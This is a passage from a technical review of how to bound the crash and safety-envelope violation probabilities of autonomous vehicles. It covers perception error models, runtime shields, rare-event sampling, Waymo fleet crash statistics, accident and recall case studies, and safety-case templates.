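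They then tested the method in CARLA with YOLO11, a newer detector, and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They built the model from 181,000 observations made in 500 drives at a constant 6 m/s, and checked it by running the braking system 500 times from 50 m at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, or 66%, with a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70%. The range calculated by the full method contained this whole interval for every bin width, whereas a model with plain estimates never did. (The calculated ranges appear only in a graph, without exact figures.) The test is good evidence that the method works for common failures, because 500 runs can measure such a high collision probability well, but no comparable check is possible for a probability of $10^{-9}$.

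The confidence level also assumes that the observations are independent. With 5 m bins, the 181,000 observations average about 4,300 per bin. If they were independent, they would determine a detection rate near 50% to within 2.5 percentage points at 95% overall confidence. But each drive supplies eight or nine successive frames per bin, and these are likely to be similar. If each drive counted only once per bin, the margin would be about 7 points. Patel and Jung found the same problem with frames from a single recording.

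A more serious limitation is that detection in the model depends only on the current state, so the model treats repeated misses at the same distance as independent. Suppose the data put the miss rate between 8% and 12%. The model's highest probability for five misses in a row is $0.12^5$, or about $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, but if the first miss always persists through all five frames, the true probability is about 0.1. The bound is then too low by a factor of about 4,000, even though the range is correct for single frames. Adding the last three results to the state, as in the 2021 model, would capture much of this persistence, but it would also multiply the number of states by eight and leave fewer observations for each.

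### A shield that tracks a set of beliefs

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use similar ranges while the system is running. Their shield checks each action the controller proposes and blocks it if it might be too dangerous. The shield cannot observe the true state, so it works with beliefs, which are probability distributions over the possible states. It needs a set of beliefs because the detector's error rates are known only to within a range, and each possible rate leads to a different belief.

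Their worked example has two abstract states, which could stand for a clear lane and a lane with an obstacle. The car starts with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 that the lane is clear, and the detector then reports no obstacle. It gives this report with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 if the lane is clear, and 0.2 to 0.4 if there is an obstacle. By Bayes' rule, the lowest and highest probabilities that the lane is clear are now

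$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.87.$$

If driving on is safe only in a clear lane, the shield compares the lower figure with a chosen threshold $\beta$. It allows the car to drive on if $\beta$ is 0.5 and blocks it if $\beta$ is 0.6. With many states, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute, so the shield encloses it in a larger and simpler set. The shield may then block extra actions, but it never allows an action that it would block using the exact set.

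The ranges contain the true error rates with probability at least $\lambda$ over the data used to build them. If they do, the system stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$, where $\gamma$ is the lowest probability that an action suited to the true state keeps the system safe for one step.

This bound falls quickly as $H$ grows. Even with $\gamma = 1$, as in all four of Scarbro and Mangal's test problems, a threshold of 0.95 guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps, or two seconds at ten decisions a second. A threshold of 0.999 guarantees a 98% chance for two seconds, 55% for a minute and almost 0% for an hour. Scarbro and Mangal acknowledge that the bound can become useless over long horizons even when the system is much safer in practice.

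None of the test problems involves braking. In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, the system failed in 25.5% of 200 runs with the full shield, compared with 35.5% with a shield that tracked a single belief. However, the full shield left the system with no permitted action in 21.5% of runs, compared with 15.5% for the single-belief shield. In emergency braking, the equivalent would be braking more often for objects that aren't there. The full shield was also too slow for the two largest problems, which had 82 and 344 states, whereas a braking model with 50 distances and 20 speeds would have 1,000.

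### Sampling crashes that almost never happen

In the five-frame example with independent misses, plain simulation would need 100,000 runs on average to produce one failure. Importance sampling deliberately makes failures more common and then corrects for this in the estimate. If the simulated detector misses half of all frames instead of a tenth, it misses five in a row in one run out of 32. Each of these runs has a weight of $(0.1/0.5)^5 = 0.00032$, the ratio of its true probability to its probability in the simulation. The estimate averages $0.00032/32 = 10^{-5}$, the correct value, and a few hundred runs are enough for a rough answer.

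*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) applies this method to emergency braking in CARLA. Two cars travel 15 m apart at 70 km/h, the front one stops abruptly, and a gap of less than 2 m counts as a crash. The paper replaces a YOLO detector with an error model trained to imitate the detector's performance on real photographs from KITTI. In 10,000 plain simulations there were no crashes, which by the $3/n$ rule supports an upper limit on the crash probability no lower than 0.0003.

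Making the detector miss half of all frames did not work either. It caused 77 crashes in 100 runs, but nearly all involved combinations of misses so improbable that their weights were tiny, and the estimated crash probability was $2.6 \times 10^{-48}$. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore let the sampling method learn when to cause misses. Over ten rounds of 100 simulations, it learned not to add misses at distances where they would do no harm, and to make them more likely as the gap became critical. In the final 100 runs the car crashed 52 times, and the estimated crash probability was $5 \times 10^{-15}$ per run, with a standard error of $3.8 \times 10^{-15}$ over ten repetitions.

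Estimating such a small probability from about 1,100 simulations is impressive, but the estimate applies only to the error model. That model gives each frame a miss probability based on the current scene, and the calculation multiplies these probabilities together. If the detector failed to recognise the car ahead throughout one emergency stop in a million, the true crash probability would be at least $10^{-6}$, or 200 million times the estimate. Small errors in the model also compound. If a crash takes eight misses in a row, doubling the miss probability in each frame makes the crash 256 times as likely.

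### Adding hazards and safety monitors

These braking models begin with an obstacle already ahead, but the number of accidents per hour also depends on how often hazards arise. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), from City, University of London and Intel, includes that frequency in its model. The car is normally in ordinary traffic, and when a hazard occurs, the car either recognises it at once or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard may cause an accident, disappear by itself or be recognised late, when braking may no longer help. The car can also react to a hazard that isn't there, and its safety monitor can fail to prevent an accident even when perception is correct.

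Popov and colleagues took the frequency and duration of hazards from the highD motorway recordings, counting a hazard whenever the time-to-collision would fall below five seconds under mild assumptions about braking and acceleration. Hazards came about 18 seconds apart on average and lasted about four seconds. They used perception errors in lidar recordings published by Lyft to get a range for how long a hazard might go unnoticed. The data did not include the probabilities that hazards lead to accidents, so they assumed values and varied them.

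With a perfect monitor and no ghosts, a car that overlooks one hazard in 10,000 has almost a 2% chance of an accident in 9,100 hours of driving. If it overlooks five in 10,000, the chance is about 8%. The lower figure is roughly $2 \times 10^{-6}$ accidents per hour, or 2,000 times the $10^{-9}$ target, and it assumes the car overlooks hazards at one-hundredth of the 1% rate that Popov and colleagues cite as realistic.

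The safety monitor had a much larger effect. If it fails to prevent an accident in one correctly recognised hazard out of a million, the chance of an accident in 9,100 hours exceeds 80%, because a car that meets a hazard every 20 seconds or so meets well over a million in that time. To stay below $10^{-9}$ accidents per hour, the monitor could fail in only about one hazard out of 200 billion. But most of these "hazards" are ordinary motorway driving, so a failure rate of one in a million may be far too pessimistic. The result depends strongly on this rate, which nobody has measured.

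Popov and colleagues also report that how long a hazard goes unnoticed has a negligible effect, so developers need not estimate it precisely. This is because their model gives an overlooked hazard the same probability of causing an accident however long it goes unnoticed. In emergency braking, a car travelling at 30 m/s loses 30 m of the distance available for stopping with each second of delay, so a model of emergency braking would have to make the accident probability depend on the delay. Ghosts also had almost no effect, but only for the assumed probabilities of an accident after unnecessary braking.

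### Does the model match the road?

Both CARLA studies by Cleaveland and colleagues ran the detector on computer-generated images, so their results apply to a simulated Prius on a simulated road. Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that realistic images are unnecessary if the error model fails as often as the real detector does in the same situations. Training on real photographs makes this more plausible, but the model also needs enough information to distinguish those situations. Their model uses the vehicle's type, position and orientation, and how much of it is hidden. They acknowledge that it omits weather, time of day and road reflections, and that it can't produce ghost detections. On photographs held back from training, it was only moderately good at predicting which vehicles the detector would miss, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

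These models also simplify the physics of braking by assuming that the brakes always deliver what the controller commands, whatever the state of the road or the tyres.

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways in which conditions on the road can differ from the data. First, a new controller may bring the car into some states more often than before. This is harmless if the model has a separate error rate for each state. For example, the earlier problem of a car that spends more time close behind lorries would disappear if "close behind a lorry" were a state. Second, the error rates themselves may change, for example in fog. Giving each error rate as a range offers some protection, but only if the new rates stay within those ranges.

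A small amount of road or test-track data can refute the model behind a crash probability of $5 \times 10^{-15}$, though such data can't confirm the probability itself. If a detector processes 20 frames a second and misses 1% of them independently, the probability that it loses a given obstacle for a whole second is $10^{-40}$. A single lapse of that length in the recordings would be enough to reject the assumption of independence. Engineers can also compare the simulated and real distributions of how long misses last and how far from the obstacle the car begins to brake.

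In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. They use data from one environment to build a model with ranges for the error rates, and calculate the highest failure probability it allows. They then collect data in the new environment and use Bayesian inference to estimate the probability that the true error rates there lie within the model's ranges. The guarantee is that, with a stated probability, the model covers the new environment, and that if it does, the failure probability is no higher than the calculated limit. They tested this on a simulated waypoint-following task and a simulated car climbing a hill, not on road vehicles.

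An assessor who wants one figure can add the two probabilities:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{failure, at worst, if the model covers the road}) + P(\text{the model does not cover the road}).$$

Suppose that an assessor of the five-frame system, with independent misses, is 80% sure that the miss rate on the road is between 5% and 15%. The model's limit is $0.15^5$, or about $8 \times 10^{-5}$, but adding the 20% chance that the rate is outside this range brings the total to about 0.2. If the assessor is 99% sure that the rate is between 5% and 30%, the model's limit rises to 0.0024, but the total falls to about 0.012 because the chance of being outside the range is only 1%. The wider range therefore supports a much stronger safety claim for the road.

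The sum is pessimistic because it counts every encounter on a road outside the model's ranges as a failure. Claiming a lower figure would need separate evidence about how likely failure could be outside those ranges. Without it, an assessor who is 99% sure that the road is within those ranges can't claim a failure probability below 1%, even if the model checker gives $10^{-9}$.

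## Evidence from road fleets and crash investigations

A crash rate from the road reflects factors that a braking model leaves out, such as worn tyres, unusual trailers and other drivers' mistakes. Driverless taxis have now driven far enough for researchers to measure their crash rates, at least for the more common kinds of crash. These rates don't measure how often the cars leave a safety envelope. Researchers also have to investigate individual crashes to learn why they happened.

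### Crash rates for driverless taxis

Nearly all the evidence concerns Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo publishes how far its cars drive, while other operators release little or no mileage (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). Its newest figures, published in September, cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta (Waymo, 2026). The rates below are crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

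| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | −95% |

The crash counts are derived from the percentages on Waymo's data page, and the intervals are calculated from those counts with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses. Three serious crashes are enough to distinguish Waymo's rate from the benchmark, since human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. But they are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the upper end of its interval is 14 times the lower end. The three may also be an undercount, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" until it has the report.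 Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and estimates of distance driven in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also corrects for underreporting to the police, which a federal estimate puts at 32%. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a system can beat it without driving as well as a careful person.

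Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, applied it to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all operators, which requires no mileage data, and its results are consistent with this. In Waymo's newest figures, the cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

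Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger provide an independent check in a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Operators had to report even trivial contacts until June 2025, so the researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

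The choice of benchmark affects the size of the reduction, most obviously in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there, which corrects for busy districts and unreported crashes, is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues counted only police-reported crashes, across the whole urbanised area, and got 1.27. Waymo's injury rate was still 76% below this lower figure. Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, also show a large reduction. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers.

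Some of the reduction in injuries occurs because Waymo's cars are often empty, not because of how they drive. California data for the third quarter of 2026 show that nearly half of Waymo's miles were driven without a passenger, as Hubbard reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, the Waymo car was empty. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy in them too, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%.

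### The same record in hours

Waymo doesn't publish its cars' average speed. At 20 mph, 271.3 million miles would take about 13.6 million hours, so three crashes with a serious injury or death amount to

$$\frac{3}{13.6 \times 10^6} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour},$$

with a 95% interval of about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ to $6 \times 10^{-7}$. This is 220 times the $10^{-9}$ target. At 30 mph, it would be 330 times the target.

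Waymo's figure includes serious injuries and crashes that other drivers caused. Mobileye's $10^{-9}$ refers to different events, so Waymo's figure does not show that its cars miss such a target. Even with no serious crashes, the fleet's record could not have confirmed $10^{-9}$, because the $3/n$ rule would still give an upper limit of $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes alone, and it reports them together with serious injuries. Human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's record of no fatal crashes over those 50 million miles is therefore weak evidence that its rate is lower. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers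 would average about six, and Waymo would need to have had no more than one to demonstrate a reduction at the usual 95% standard.

Estimates for small subgroups also rest on few crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, based on three crashes, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo has since reported reductions in injury crashes of 84% in Austin and 86% for cyclists.

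### New software and new roads

These totals combine many versions of the software. For example, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers the recall of software that the company had begun replacing in November 2024, and the total still includes the miles driven on that version. Waymo defends combining versions as standard practice in studies of car safety, since dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse.

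The reduction in injury crashes has been fairly stable as the software changed. It was 80% over the first 7.1 million miles and is now 82% over 271.3 million. Updates are therefore unlikely to have made the cars much worse on average, but a serious new fault could easily go unnoticed in these figures. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. If a release had doubled its rate of serious crashes at the start of that quarter, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance of no serious crash before the quarter ended.

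Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in cities where Waymo does not yet operate. None of its current cities gets much snow, and Waymo limits its comparison to surface streets because it has driven few freeway miles. The crash record therefore provides little direct evidence of how safe the software will be when a company expands to snowy roads or freeways. Several of the recalls in 2026 concerned freeways.

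### From crashes to violations

The crash statistic closest to the RSS following rule is the number of times a car runs into the one ahead. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars did this twice in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. At 20 mph, it comes to about $8 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. The corresponding rate of envelope violations depends on how often a violation ends in a collision:

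$$\text{violations per hour} = \frac{\text{collisions per hour}}{P(\text{collision} \mid \text{violation})}.$$

A violation occurs about every 1,250 hours if one in 1,000 ends in a collision, and nearly every hour if one in a million does. Both rates are consistent with the same two crashes, and as with Bernhard's lane-change calculation, nobody has measured the factor that would decide between them. Violations are frequent in the recordings of German motorways, which suggests that the share ending in a collision could be very small.

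Other road users make the factor smaller. If a robotaxi misjudges a gap and pulls out, the driver behind may brake and prevent a collision. If that driver instead swerves and hits a third car, the crash does not count in Waymo's comparison unless something touches the Waymo vehicle. This exclusion is reasonable because police data do not count untouched vehicles either, but it removes some of the cases most relevant to estimating violations.

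Many crashes, on the other hand, provide no evidence about the car's own perception. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles, 28 were standing still before the crash. Teoh and colleagues judged that 54 of the 64 were not the main contributor to the crash, five were, and another five may have been. The crashes involving those last ten vehicles could have resulted from errors in perception, prediction or planning, and the coded data do not distinguish between these causes. The written accounts might, but companies redact parts of nearly all of them.

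Ghosts, or detections of objects that aren't there, are especially hard to find in crash reports. A car that brakes for one may be hit from behind, and the crash will be reported as another driver striking a stationary or slowing car. Waymo's cars were hit from behind in two-vehicle crashes 40% less often than human drivers' cars, but the interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.35 to 1.03. Because that range includes 1, the difference could be due to chance. Unnecessary braking may have caused some of the Waymo crashes, but counting those would require the cars' own recordings.

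### The pedestrian in Tempe

Investigators fill some of this gap by reconstructing what a system registered and when. The best documented case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car with a human operator at the wheel hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s), so she was roughly 110 m away. With a response time of half a second and moderate braking at 4 m/s², a car can stop from that speed in about 61 m, so the system detected her in ample time to stop.

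The software classified the pedestrian first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly predicted her path. A changing class can spoil a prediction in two ways. The predicted path depends on the class, because a vehicle usually follows its lane while a pedestrian may cross it. And if the software discards an object's earlier positions whenever the class changes, it loses the evidence that the object has been moving sideways. More fundamentally, investigators found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019).

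The system recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it would have taken harder braking than the design allowed. In that situation, the system relied on the operator to take over and did not brake just to reduce the severity of a crash. The operator had been looking down, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. At that speed, a car travels about 21 m in 1.2 seconds. Had the car begun braking at 7 m/s² after 0.3 seconds, it would have hit her at about 20 mph.

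NTSB describes unstable classification, a wrong predicted path and a situation that the design did not provide for. These are not measurement noise, so adding a margin for position errors to the following distance would not have addressed them. A method such as PURSS, which requires actions that are safe in every credible scene, might have addressed them, but only if those scenes included a pedestrian crossing at that point. Any confidence that developers had calculated without that possibility would have been wrong. The crash also violated an assumption unrelated to perception, that the car makes the prescribed response once it detects a danger.

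Even with this much detail, the crash cannot be attributed to perception alone. The NTSB also criticised the operator's distraction, Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its decision to remove a second operator from the car. A table listing one cause per crash would omit most of these factors.

### A towed truck hit twice

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* describes a narrower fault. Waymo's software could wrongly predict the movement of a vehicle being towed at a persistent angle rather than directly behind the tow truck. One Waymo car hit a pickup truck being towed this way. A second hit the same truck several minutes later, according to a company statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (2024). Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

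The error was systematic, since two cars with the same software made the same mistake when faced with the same unusual sight, and a third would probably have done so too. In a probabilistic envelope, the error would have invalidated the predicted distribution of the truck's movements, which presumably assigned almost no probability to a truck travelling at an angle to its wheels. A worst-case limit on how fast any object can move sideways might have worked better, because it does not depend on predicting where the truck is heading.

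The second collision also matters for the statistics in the previous sections. Calculations from fleet mileage usually treat each car's hours as independent, but cars running the same software version share its defects. In its 2024 and 2025 recall filings, Waymo estimates that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect. One of these filings, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), covers 672 vehicles. When a new hazard appears in one city, every car that encounters it may therefore fail within the same hour.

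### Closed lanes and school buses

Two further faults were found without any reported collision. In June 2026, Waymo recalled software that could let cars enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons. Either the car gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which is a planning error, or it failed to recognise the construction zone, which is a miss. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing three cars that had driven into restricted construction zones on separate occasions. Days later, Waymo filed another recall, for closed freeway lanes, with the remedy still in development, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. On the same day, it filed one for cars that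 did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the entire driverless fleet.

Repeated entries into closed lanes suggest a persistent failure in one type of situation rather than random sensor noise. A safety envelope defined by distances and speeds would not detect this failure if the lane ahead were empty, and the car could keep a perfect following distance throughout the construction zone. Widening the margins would not fix the problem, because the error lies in assuming that the envelope includes every state that matters.

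The school-bus fault was in the decision rule. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars yielded but could set off again too early. Waymo explains in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software could treat the waiting car as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. Perfect perception would not have prevented this. Even if the error distribution in a probabilistic envelope were exactly right, the car would still have broken the rule, because it did not carry out the prescribed response.

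Waymo said that by 17 November 2025 it had fully deployed a correction to how its cars respond to stopped school buses. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the correction worked and said that most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. This is good evidence that the correction did not eliminate the fault, but not that the fault became more frequent. Waymo's total mileage rose from 171 million at the end of 2025 to 271 million six months later, so incidents could have increased even if the rate per mile fell. To measure the change in frequency, NHTSA would need to know how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus before and after the correction.

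### From a case to a frequency

A single well-documented case proves that a type of failure exists, and it can also refute a very strict claim. Suppose a developer had claimed at most $10^{-9}$ misses per hour for a fleet with 13.6 million hours of driving. At that rate, the chance of even one miss in those hours is 1.4%, so a single crash that investigators traced to a miss would be strong evidence against the claim. The collisions with the towed truck would also be strong evidence against an equally strict claim about wrong predictions of movement.

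Estimating a frequency from such a case is much harder. With one observed event, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.025 to 5.6, a factor of about 220. The assessor must also choose a denominator. For the towed truck, it could be hours of driving, encounters with vehicles under tow, or encounters with vehicles towed at an angle, and the filing includes none of these numbers. Some kinds of cases are also more likely to reach regulators than others. A collision leaves damage and a school bus may have witnesses, but if a car fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, probably nobody will report it.

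Developers can learn more from a case than regulators can, because they have the recordings. Once they know that angled trucks are a problem, they can search the fleet's data for similar encounters and count how many the software predicted wrongly, including those in which nothing happened. That count would give them a failure rate for a known hazard. If they also recorded the true gaps, they could estimate how often such a failure leads to a violation and how often a violation leads to a crash. The public crash data and recall filings contain no such counts.

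## Safety cases that carry a stated maximum probability

A developer who had such counts could use them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim might be that the car crashes at most once in $10^8$ hours, while the evidence at the bottom concerns detectors, traffic and brakes, and the argument has to connect the two. *The missing link* quotes two sample claims from an earlier template: that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence, and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template gives no way to work out how a change in the detector's 87% would affect the limit of 89 crashes per million miles.

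### From a top claim to single frames

*The missing link* proposes a template called ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception) to make this connection. Its top claim is that the probability of errors by one perception component causing a crash is below a stated maximum, assuming that the rest of the vehicle works as designed. The developer divides this maximum among "hazardous misperception patterns". Each pattern pairs a vulnerable situation, such as the left turn across traffic mentioned earlier, with the sequences of perception errors that could cause a crash there.

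For pattern $i$, let $S_i$ be the vulnerable situation, $M_i$ the sequence of errors and $C$ a crash. The limit on the top claim is then

$$P(C) \le r + \sum_i P(S_i)\,P(M_i \mid S_i)\,P(C \mid S_i, M_i),$$

where $r$ covers crashes that fit none of the listed patterns. The developer must also show that $M_i$ includes every sequence of errors that could cause a crash in situation $S_i$. Otherwise some crashes in that situation would be missing from the sum.

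Suppose, with invented figures, that a car comes upon a stopped vehicle in its lane once in 100 hours. In $10^{-5}$ of these cases the detector loses the vehicle for long enough to be dangerous, and one such loss in ten ends in a crash. The rate is

$$0.01 \times 10^{-5} \times 0.1 = 10^{-8} \text{ crashes per hour}.$$

If the claim were about envelope violations, the developer could leave out the last factor and count every such loss as a violation. The limit would then be $10^{-7}$ per hour.

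Splitting the claim cuts the required testing only tenfold if the evidence comes from ordinary driving. Showing $10^{-8}$ directly, at 95% confidence, requires 300 million hours without a crash. Showing the middle factor requires 300,000 encounters with stopped vehicles, none involving the dangerous loss, and collecting them would take 30 million hours of ordinary driving. To save more, engineers would have to stage the situation on a test track, simulate it, or calculate the probability of the whole sequence from the errors in single frames.

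ISCaP uses the last of these methods. The developer first separates conditions that affect perception without changing the driving task, such as lighting or the colour of the car ahead. They then use the linking expression for each condition, as in the earlier braking example, to put an upper limit on the probability of the whole sequence.

### A worked case with a lidar detector

The paper's case study concerns a car with a top speed of 40 km/h that approaches a stopped vehicle. A lidar detector called PointPillars processes ten frames a second. From physics and simulation, the researchers calculated that the shortest dangerous interruption in braking is 0.48 s, or five frames. The tracking software drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If the misses are independent and each has probability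 $p$, the linking expression is

$$P(\text{at least 14 misses}) \le \sum_{l=14}^{55} \binom{55}{l} p^l (1-p)^{55-l}.$$

The researchers measured $p$ on frames from KITTI, separately for ordinary scenes and for crowded ones, which have more than ten objects within 40 m. They then used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
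| Observed miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate used in the calculation | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Limit on 14 or more misses | $1.15 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.06 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Highest share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two limits by the shares gives about $10^{-4}$ per approach. The paper conservatively assumes that every such sequence ends in a crash and that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every intersection, with intersections 500 m apart. The final limit is $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$.

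That figure is per frame, so it is not as close to the field's targets as it looks. At 36,000 frames an hour, it comes to 0.008 crashes per hour, or one about every 126 hours. The car's true rate could be far lower because the assumptions are pessimistic, but the evidence does not support claiming a lower rate.

Almost 90% of the limit comes from crowded scenes because the sample there is small, even though the detector missed a smaller share of vehicles in them. Using the observed miss rate of 4.5% instead of its upper limit of 11% would reduce the limit for crowded scenes from $2 \times 10^{-3}$ to about $10^{-7}$. A few hundred more crowded frames would probably strengthen this safety case more than a better detector would. The sample is also too small for the normal approximation the paper uses to calculate the interval. With three misses in 67 frames, the exact upper limit on the miss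 rate is about 15% instead of 11%, and this alone raises the overall limit roughly sixteenfold.

The linking expression also depends on its assumption of independence. The researchers consider this assumption appropriate for typical cars, but expect that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 were unusual in this way, the dangerous sequence would occur in at least $10^{-3}$ of approaches, ten times the limit for all approaches.

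### How the product can go wrong

Each factor in the product must be conditional on the ones before it. Multiplying overall averages can give a very different answer, as this invented example shows. The averages in the last column come from the stopped-vehicle example.

| | Dry (90% of hours) | Wet (10% of hours) | Average over all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations per hour | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.01 |
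| Dangerous losses per situation | $10^{-6}$ | $9.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Crashes per dangerous loss | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Crashes per hour | $2.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The product of the three averages is $10^{-8}$, but the true rate is 28 times as high because rain makes all three factors worse at once. Even perfectly measured averages would give the wrong result. Multiplying the three factors within each kind of weather and then averaging the products gives the true rate.

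A similar error occurs when the factors come from different sources. A developer might take the frequency of stopped vehicles from motorway recordings, the miss rate from a city data set and the share of crashes from a simulator with dry roads. Together, these numbers don't describe any road the car drives on. The factors can also use different definitions. If the frequency counts only stopped vehicles within 50 m but the miss rate covers all distances, their product has no clear meaning.

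Hazards missing from the list are harder to deal with. Twenty patterns at $10^{-8}$ each add up to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, before adding the residual $r$, which the case study leaves unspecified. The paper mentions a possible starting point, a federal list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles, leaving 0.6%. Converting that share to an hourly rate requires a crash rate. The human drivers in the insurance institute's comparison with Waymo had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. At 20 mph, 0.6% of that is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, or 50 times the limit for the stopped vehicle. Even this figure assumes that machines fail in the same situations as people, but few human drivers would misjudge where a towed truck was going because it sat at an angle.

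If a safety case relies on three limits, each from a procedure that is right at least 95% of the time, all three hold together at least 85% of the time, because their error rates add up to at most 15%. To reach 95% confidence in all three, the developer needs 98.3% confidence in each.

### What the argument must establish

A claim that a car violates its safety envelope at no more than a stated hourly rate rests on seven premises.

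| Premise | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The claim defines a violation by true distances and speeds. | A formula with fixed parameters, and a reference instrument that measures the true gap |
| Perception errors stay within stated bounds in the operating conditions, and misses and persistent errors have limits of their own. | Independent drives compared with a reference system, with the frames kept in order |
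| Errors within those bounds do not cause a violation. | A proof, plus track tests of its assumptions about brakes and response times |
| The hourly limit follows from the limits per decision or per situation. | The union bound, or measurements of how often error episodes begin and how long they last |
| The car notices when it leaves the operating conditions. | Staged tests at the boundary, and a search of fleet recordings for departures it overlooked |
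| Confidence in each premise is high enough for the overall claim. | Sample sizes, outside review and deliberate attempts to refute the argument |
| The argument still holds after changes to the car or its surroundings. | Repeated tests for each software version, fleet monitoring and rules for withdrawing the claim |

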